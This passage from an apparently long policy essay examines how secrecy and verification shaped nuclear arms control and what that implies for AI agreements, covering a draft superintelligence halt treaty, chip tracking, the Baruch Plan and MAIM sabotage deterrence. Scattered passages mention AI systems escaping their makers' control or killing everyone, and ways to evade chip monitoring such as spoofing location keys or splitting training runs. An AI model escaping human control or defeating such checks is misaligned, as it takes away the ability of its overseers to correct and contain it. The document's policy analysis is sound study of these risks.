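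Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing a violation can damage a treaty in two ways. Through what they call the threat mechanism, a neighbour learns that it is in danger and arms itself. Through the pessimism mechanism, distant states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and expect less disgrace if they cheat too. American officials feared both that Egypt and Syria would seek weapons or Soviet protection and that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden would feel freer to build a bomb.

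Carnegie and Carson model the enforcer's choice using three states. State A may break the rules. The enforcer, E, can see whether A has broken them, but State B cannot.

1. A decides whether to break the rules.
2. If A does so, E either reveals the violation or conceals it.
3. If E reveals it, A either backs down or carries on and accepts a punishment.
4. B decides whether to break the rules as well, knowing only what E has revealed.

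Let E gain θ for each state that complies in the end and pay a small cost s for concealing a violation. If B would keep to the rules as long as E said nothing, E's payoffs are:

| | E reveals | E conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A would back down | 2θ | θ − s |
| A would carry on, but B would not copy it | θ | θ − s |
| A would carry on, and B would copy it | 0 | θ − s |

E therefore conceals a violation only when it cannot stop A and B would copy A.

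B knows that E may do this, so silence does not fully reassure it. Let ω be the value B places on each state's compliance, b the value of having weapons, and d the added security that weapons give B if A has them too. If B thinks there is a probability k that A is secretly cheating, it complies only when

k ≤ (ω − b) / d.

For example, let ω be 3, b be 2 and d be 4, so that B tolerates a risk of up to 25%. Suppose that 40 of every 100 states in A's position would cheat, and that E could force 24 of them to back down. E reveals those 24 and conceals the other 16. B then hears nothing in 76 cases. A is cheating in 16 of them, or 21%, so B complies. But if E could force only 16 to back down, it would conceal the other 24. A would then be cheating in 29% of the cases where B hears nothing, so B would arm itself even though A was usually innocent.

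A promise by the enforcer, E, to reveal everything could prevent this if B believed it, but B would not, because E would still do better to hide any violation it could not stop. Carnegie and Carson also show that concealment fails if B knows exactly what A wants and how hard E can punish A, because B can then work out that A has cheated.

The mathematics covers only the threat mechanism. It leaves out pessimism because it assumes that a state's reward for complying does not depend on how many others comply. The case for pessimism therefore rests on the documents.

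Carnegie and Carson studied 13 nuclear programmes. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them (those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq) and shared its information about the other eight. All 13 choices match the model's predictions. However, the same researchers judged both the conditions and the outcomes, and several of the cases fit a simpler explanation, that governments protect their friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not American allies, but in the 1980s Washington favoured Iraq in its war with Iran and needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The documents on Israel are better evidence, because in them officials say they want secrecy to stop other states from following Israel's example.

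It is hard to say whether the policy worked. American officials hoped that silence would delay other countries' nuclear weapons by at least five to ten years, and no Arab state has built one. But Iraq and Libya both tried, and Israel's neighbours suspected the truth all along. Because the understanding had no published text, later presidents also had to decide whether to honour it, and Israel asked each new one to do so. Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in 2018 that four presidents, from Bill Clinton to Donald Trump, had signed secret letters that Israeli officials took as a promise not to press Israel to disarm.

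### A vault for other states' secrets

A state that wants to expose a violation may keep quiet because the evidence would reveal how it found out, a problem called the disclosure dilemma. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson call the gain from exposing a rival the incrimination benefit, and the harm done when others change their behaviour in response the adaptation cost. In 1962 Kennedy won support around the world by publishing photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to a CIA memo the next year, "US intelligence was goaded into revealing so much about its workings" that the Soviets would know which mistakes to avoid.

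If a government accuses its rival without publishing the evidence, others will discount the accusation because the government has an interest in being believed. Showing the evidence only to close allies does not help much either. For example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but also need votes from Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

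Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can solve this by letting states give it evidence in confidence. The body's experts test the evidence against other information, perhaps by sending inspectors, and publish a finding without the sensitive details. For this to work, states have to believe that the body can keep secrets and is impartial.

Some evidence suggests that states share more intelligence when it is better protected. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that states shared more with the IAEA after it strengthened its protection of secrets. The agency's reforms followed the end of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War, which also gave states new reasons to share, so we cannot credit all of the increase to better protection.

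Intelligence creates risks for the body that receives it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts these risks because he thinks arms control agreements cannot be verified well without intelligence. In 2012 someone leaked a graph about Iran's alleged weapons research to the Associated Press. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a research institute, warned that the International Atomic Energy Agency would lose credibility if it did not vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully. A vault where states deposit secrets also gives power to those with the best spies, since they choose what to deposit and can leave out secrets about their friends.

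Secrecy can be useful even when it is imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but that the protection was still useful because it kept everyone else out. Such protection is good enough for American evidence against a small country, but it would be much less useful for evidence about a secret superintelligence project in China or the United States, because the accused state would be one of the few able to break in.

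### When secrecy blocks help that both sides want

An accidental nuclear explosion anywhere would endanger everyone, so even enemies have a reason to help each other prevent one. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) examines why the United States has given this help to some countries and not others. It has helped an enemy and refused a partner. It shared basic safety methods with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, but withheld more complex ones from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, even after Pakistan became a partner in the war in Afghanistan.

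Ding thinks the difference lies largely in the technology. A country can share a simple safety method by describing the idea. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of removing the Jupiters, gave a public speech that mentioned electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. Soviet engineers could design their own locks from that idea without seeing an American warhead.

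More advanced locks are built into the weapon itself. An American engineer helping a rival install one needs to know how the rival's warhead works, and may reveal a good deal about American warheads while explaining what to do. Much of this know-how is tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. Engineers from both countries have to work together long enough to find out what they can safely discuss.

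American and Russian weapons scientists cooperated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States shared complex methods with Russia from 1994 to 2007. American cooperation with China ended before it reached that stage. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China started late in nuclear science, power and safety and was "eager to learn". American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s but stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

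Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of good relations between governments. Russia had both with the United States in the 1990s. Pakistan was also suspicious, because its officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. But Ding's account does explain how secrecy can keep two governments from cooperating even when both want safer weapons, since they cannot discuss the problem without discussing their secrets.

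### Warnings and safety methods for AI

There is no public evidence of a secret bargain on AI between the United States and China. Italians who suspected a secret bargain over the Jupiter missiles could point to a sudden American concession and an unexplained deadline. On AI, Washington tightened its chip restrictions, rather than easing them, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The missing details of the two countries' incident channel are not evidence of a bargain either.

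The channel could still run into the disclosure dilemma. Suppose American intelligence learns from intercepted messages that a Chinese laboratory has lost control of a model. Warning China might help both countries, but it would also reveal that someone was reading the laboratory's messages. A government that reported its own accident would disclose what it had been building and how badly it had controlled the system.

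A useful warning could leave most of this out. The receiving government needs to know what the system is doing, which computers are at risk and how to protect them, but not how the developer trained the model or how the sender learned of the accident. But a warning without evidence is easy to mistake for a trick, especially if the sender asks its rival to shut down a data centre. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that warnings will include evidence the receiver can check, such as a sample of malicious code.

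Under an agreement to halt AI training, the enforcer would again have reasons to hide violations. If the United States discovered a Chinese violation that it could not stop, revealing it might lead American companies and other countries to resume training. A president who wanted to preserve the halt might therefore hide the violation, as Nixon hid Israel's weapons. Secrecy would be more dangerous with AI because a hidden training programme could extend its lead every month, whereas Israel's arsenal posed much the same threat whether or not its neighbours knew about it.

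Rivals could share simple AI safety methods by publishing them, as researchers already do. A method that depends on a model's internal workings is more like an advanced warhead lock, because a developer may need to reveal its code or training data to get help. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Common testing procedures and tools for verifying agreements are probably safer places to start, since neither requires a developer to explain how it builds its best models.

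If Ding is right, scientists need to begin this work well before an emergency and continue it when their governments quarrel. American and Chinese nuclear experts are trying to do this. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, rivalry has derailed official cooperation in the field, but experts from both countries met again in July 2026 at the training centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

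## How limits on AI could extend surveillance

An agreement to limit AI would require governments to watch their own companies and citizens as well as each other. Unlike missiles, which belong to states, most AI chips belong to private companies, and the people who know how to use them can change employers freely.

The fullest draft of a halt shows how far the monitoring might go. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the monitoring. Either government could veto that body's decisions. The draft sets these limits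 on the operations used in training, which its authors call guesses that need further study:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars.

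### From chip factories to publications

Monitoring would begin at the factories that make AI chips and their memory. Inspectors would record each chip's production, sale and transfer until its installation in a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production. This would directly affect few people because the industry is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

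Many more owners would have to register their chips. The draft covers any connected group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. The government would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property, but a university with a small cluster might have to send it to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

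Inside the data centre, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of evidence. Security features in the chips could log their activity, network taps could intercept the data passing between them, and sensors could measure their power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they fail if everyone involved is loyal or lies well.

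The draft would add cameras and resident inspectors, and perhaps let the American and Chinese governments switch chips off remotely. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered, so both could hold details of the computing done by a company in Brazil. Military and intelligence data centres, though, could receive less intrusive checks. Governments would find this easier to accept, but monitoring would be lightest where a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

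Checks on chips can also expose the customers who rent them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a less intrusive option. Operators could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code. This would not help if the danger came from using an existing model. Someone would then have to monitor every copy of the model and the requests people sent to it.

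Even without a treaty, American lawmakers are already turning their attention to cloud customers. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips. To apply such a rule, a provider would have to identify its customers and find out where they come from, including those doing nothing wrong.

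Before training a model between the draft's two limits, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. It could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model at any stage. Training data can contain medical records, bank details and trade secrets. The draft would require a log of who looked at the data and would bar inspectors from taking any of it away. Foreign officials would still see the records of people in the data, probably without those people knowing.

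The monitoring of researchers would be more personal. The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI across scattered sites, or to get around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, but its presence might deter the researcher from reporting a violation. The verification report that describes the six layers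 says better lie detectors could help, but warns that governments could abuse them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. They suggest that states could also monitor people who design or manufacture chips, if they are willing to pay for it. About a million people work for the main chip companies, but only a few thousand of them may be crucial.

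The draft would also forbid anyone to publish, teach or fund banned research. Its closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen working alone. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Millions of people have taken courses in machine learning, far more than knew how to work on nuclear weapons in 1946. The draft permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis, but a better way to train a diagnostic model may also be a better way to train a general one. Officials would have to decide such cases one by one and could punish researchers who misjudged what was allowed.

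### Why the reach may grow

Because algorithms keep improving, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep blocking the same capability, a limit that starts at 10^24 operations would therefore have to be

10^24 / 3^t

after t years, which is about 3.7 × 10^22 after three.

The number of chips needed to pose a risk also falls. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because, at half their top speed, they would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. Few violators would wait that long. The table shows how this two-year margin shrinks and how small a cluster governments would have to register to preserve it.

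| Years since the start | Limit that blocks the same capability | Time 16 H100s would need | H100s that would need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |

By the third year, the register would have to include desktop computers with a few high-end gaming cards. Nobody has published a count of how many sites this would add, but there are far more small owners than large ones. The number of sites could grow even if the number of chips didn't, since 160,000 H100s could fill 10,000 clusters of 16 or sit in 160,000 separate machines. Small sites are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

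The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months. If halving took 14 months, the limit after three years would be 1.7 × 10^23. If it took 5 months, the limit would be 6.8 × 10^21, which is below the level at which monitoring begins under the draft.

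The more recent *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, traces most of the gains to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests. If this pattern continues, the limit might fall more slowly as it nears what a small cluster can do. But Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, so their rate leaves out later improvements such as training models to reason, and including those could make it faster. Threefold a year is a reasonable planning assumption, but too uncertain to rely on as a forecast for a decade.

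The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop this decline. If they reduced the improvement to 20% a year, the limit would need to fall only to 5.8 × 10^23 after three years. Governments that want a long halt therefore have to watch either researchers closely or smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues favor watching researchers, because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

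Cheats could also spread a training run across many sites. The report Scher co-wrote considers sites of about 5,000 chips, individually too small for a large run but able to complete one together. It concludes that governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it can exempt smaller projects. The draft treaty's threshold is hundreds of times lower, so it would cover some of those projects.

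The draft's voting rules would make the monitoring easier to expand than to reduce. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size at which owners must register or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Once both had approved it, either could veto a return to the old rules.

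### Bostrom's argument for extreme surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines how far this could go in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, which by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials. Physicists did not know in advance that nuclear weapons would need rare materials and large factories, so humanity was partly lucky that they did.

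He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably solve global problems together or stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and among billions of people there are always a few who would destroy civilisation if they could.

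Surveillance follows from the argument only if the dangerous invention is cheap, widely available and too destructive for society to defend against or recover from. If one person in ten million would use it, that is 800 people in a world of eight billion. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, police would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, and ordinary policing never comes close to that. If only five organisations could build it, a 98% chance of stopping each would be enough.

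Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He does not recommend building it. He says the hypothesis, if true, gives a reason for such surveillance, but other reasons might outweigh it, and he discusses the danger that a despot would take control of the system. He also thinks some of the capacity might have to exist beforehand, because a black ball could spread faster than governments could respond.

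Superintelligence does not yet meet his condition of being cheap. If only a few companies and governments can build it, the world needs cooperation between states much more than surveillance of individuals. Falling compute requirements could change this.

### The case against restricting who can build AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models.

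Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation policies would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a model of a given capability keeps falling. An enforcer would have to restrict more people more severely every year. They also think these policies would make society more fragile. If a few companies supplied all the models, one flaw could affect every product built on them, and those companies would have great power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience by strengthening defences where attacks occur. For example, better email filters and web browsers can help stop AI-written phishing emails without controlling who has a language model.

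Scher and colleagues reply that defence cannot always keep up with attack. Biological weapons may remain easier to use than to defend against, and attackers may have better AI first even when defenders could eventually protect every system. They disagree more deeply with Narayanan and Kapoor about recovery. A society can learn from repeated phishing attacks, but it could not learn from losing control of a superintelligence that killed everyone. Resilience is no substitute for prevention if that danger is realistic, but if it is not, the monitoring would have enormous drawbacks and little benefit.

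The objection about concentrated power applies less to a complete halt than to a licensing system, because under a halt nobody could legally build the most powerful models. But the American and Chinese governments would still decide who could use large amounts of computing power, and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about enforcement also holds however dangerous superintelligence is, because the danger would not make small computing clusters any easier to find.

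### When monitoring sites becomes monitoring people

People who favour limits reply that watching a few large facilities is very different from watching a population. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, but neither arrangement puts people who live nearby under surveillance. International nuclear inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras. A halt that covered only data centres with thousands of chips would involve similar monitoring, and calling it mass surveillance would be an exaggeration.

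The reply fails once people can do at home, or by linking small computers, what the agreement forbids. In the threefold case above, this takes about three years. It would fail sooner if a model that anyone could download were dangerous to run. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, using these models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement became harder to rely on in October 2026, when Rendall and colleagues argued that AI coding agents might already be starting an intelligence explosion.

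The reply never holds for restrictions on research, because those apply to people from the start. A narrower agreement could leave research alone, accept a gradual loss of control over capability, and use the time gained for safety work. It could also bar governments from monitoring clusters below a certain size without a new treaty. Cheats could exploit both concessions, so it could not deliver the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues want.

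They accept that governments could abuse their system but think the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a private company built a superintelligence that it could control, between one and ten people might command the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong for anyone who expects such a system soon, but weaker for those who expect superintelligence to take much longer or to escape its makers' control, since the monitoring would be certain and the dictatorship only possible. A halt might also fail after governments had built the register, the cameras and the files on researchers. Governments could then use all of it at home while racing each other to build superintelligence.

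### The dispute over tracking chips

Rivalry itself is leading to monitoring. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator demanded an explanation and documents about alleged security risks. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

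Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches, arguing that hackers would find and use them. The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a hidden feature, but Nvidia could not easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors didn't have one. China had some reason for suspicion. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, though these were in the packaging and the servers, not in the design of the chip.

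A server in a known place can track a chip without a backdoor by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method reveals only the chip's general location, not what it is running. However, it depends on a secret key inside the chip, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

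Lawmakers proposed to require such checks in the Chip Security Act of May 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose location signals, periodic audits or another method. Rehman objects that smugglers can prepare for audits they can predict, so inspections need to come at random or at very short notice.

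The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has publicly opposed the requirement, calling it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 it had announced software that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres and could indicate which country each chip is in.

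Congress is now close to requiring some form of chip tracking. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that day that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

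A treaty could use the same technology on different terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Chinese companies would then accept monitoring in return for access. The defence bill offers no such exchange, because it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If the United States later proposed jointly controlled tracking, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether it was the same tool with a new name.

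## Punishing a great power that breaks the rules

Tracking chips could help governments discover that a country had broken an agreement on AI. They would then have to make that country stop, which is much harder if it has nuclear weapons. American officials worked on a similar problem in 1946, when they drew up plans to control the atomic bomb while only the United States had it.

### The Baruch Plan

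The most detailed plan came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants, who thought that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating. They instead proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's raw materials for atomic energy and do all the work that could lead to a bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

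No government could then lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out its purpose. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be hard to turn into explosive. Other scientists soon called this impractical, and they were right. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, none would have a large head start. The consultants relied on this balance and did not propose punishments.

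President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to present the American plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made their plan tougher. Under his version, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters. He presented the plan in June 1946, and within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons.

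| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does dangerous work** | A UN authority | A UN authority, though private companies mine and refine uranium | States keep their plants but may not make weapons |
| **First large step** | Gradual exchange of information | A survey of Soviet raw materials | Destruction of all atomic bombs |
| **When the US gives up its bombs** | At the end | At the end | Within three months |
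| **Punishment** | None set out | Swift and certain, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws |

*Pravda*'s first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan objected to the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States could have gone on making bombs for most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both immediately. If Washington then abandoned the agreement, it would still have its bombs and would know much more about where to target them. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

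Negotiators can divide disarmament into small steps so that neither side risks much at once. This works less well for secrets, because a country cannot take back information its rival has seen. An AI agreement would have the same problem if China had to declare all its data centres before the United States relaxed its chip controls.

Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, which mattered less than he thought. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act without the Security Council's permission. If they were unwilling to go to war, winning a vote would not help them. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for his plan, but it failed because the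 Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

### How secrecy affected the American position

Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took less than four. Part of his confidence came from a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which he could not mention to people who doubted his estimate. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard, who had all helped start or run the bomb project, expected the Soviets to succeed much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case.

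Secrecy also kept American officials from knowing how many atomic bombs the country had. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196, including reserves, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Because the government overestimated both its arsenal and how long its monopoly would last, it had less reason to bargain them away.

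Meanwhile the Soviet Union learned a great deal. In February 1946, news reports about its atomic spies turned many Americans against sharing anything. Groves had approved an official history of the project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had a passage about an unexpected reactor problem removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

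### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would not have saved international control, because it had too many other reasons to fail. Many American officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army. Stalin was committed to building his own and opposed foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The two governments were also quarrelling over Iran, Turkey and Eastern Europe. Only unlikely changes, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides, might have brought success.

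Their judgement is probably right about the outcome, but it is hard to tell how much each cause mattered from a single failure that had so many. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The explanation based on inspections, which Zaidi and Dafoe take from Coe and Vaynman, is especially hard to test, since a ruler determined to have a bomb would have refused even harmless inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. But he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

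Baruch's threat of punishment gave Moscow a reason to object, though we cannot tell whether it made a Soviet refusal more likely. In 1946 only the United States could have carried out an atomic attack on a violator, and its allies dominated the UN. The rule would have applied to every country, but in practice it would have let the United States punish the Soviet Union.

Some Americans wanted to use force without waiting for a treaty. Several air force generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed coercing the Soviet Union into accepting the Baruch Plan by threatening to bomb its atomic plants if it refused.

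Truman never gave such an order. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, its planners did not know where to find many of the Soviet plants, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Americans were tired of war, and many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence about Soviet progress could have prompted a war. If so, Soviet secrecy protected the programme partly by letting Americans believe they had plenty of time.

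### How MAIM would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would stand by while a rival used AI to gain complete dominance. They expect threatened states to sabotage such a project. Their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is to make the threat of sabotage clear enough that nobody starts one.

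A state that feared a rival's project could increase the pressure in steps:

1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has advanced.
2. It secretly interferes with the work, for example by using hackers or insiders to spoil a training run.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on the power or cooling of a data centre.
4. It physically attacks the data centre.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

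Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the early steps would be enough. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. But under MAIM, states threaten to ruin a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear powers do.

The threat can deter only if governments know what would trigger it. The main trigger Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Each government would also need to know enough about its rival's work to tell such a project from an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore want governments to discuss their limits, agree on the order of steps in an escalation and accept inspections. They also recommend building data centres away from cities,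 so that an attack would kill fewer people, and leaving them vulnerable to sabotage. Burying data centres would protect them, and rivals could take this as a sign that the government was seeking dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not think governments would keep to a moratorium that nobody was prepared to enforce. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the main critics and presents sabotage as a route to enforceable agreements. Governments would start with the threats they can already make and later add inspections.

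### Can a rival see when to act?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that governments can see enough of a rival's progress, because counting chips and data centres does not reveal a better algorithm or model design. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained for much less than comparable American systems cost. Senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models, some at several sites.

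A government can therefore see a bid for superintelligence where there is none, or miss a real one. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for such a bid and recommend sabotage. If they missed a new method China was using, the United States might do nothing until China was too far ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous but say the danger comes from the race itself, since frightened governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world. But it does not show that threatening sabotage in advance would leave governments better informed, and Arnold gives reasons to expect it to leave them worse informed.

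David Abecassis, who helped write the draft halt agreement described in the previous section, makes a broader criticism in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

- A state cannot do what others want to prevent without crossing a stated limit.
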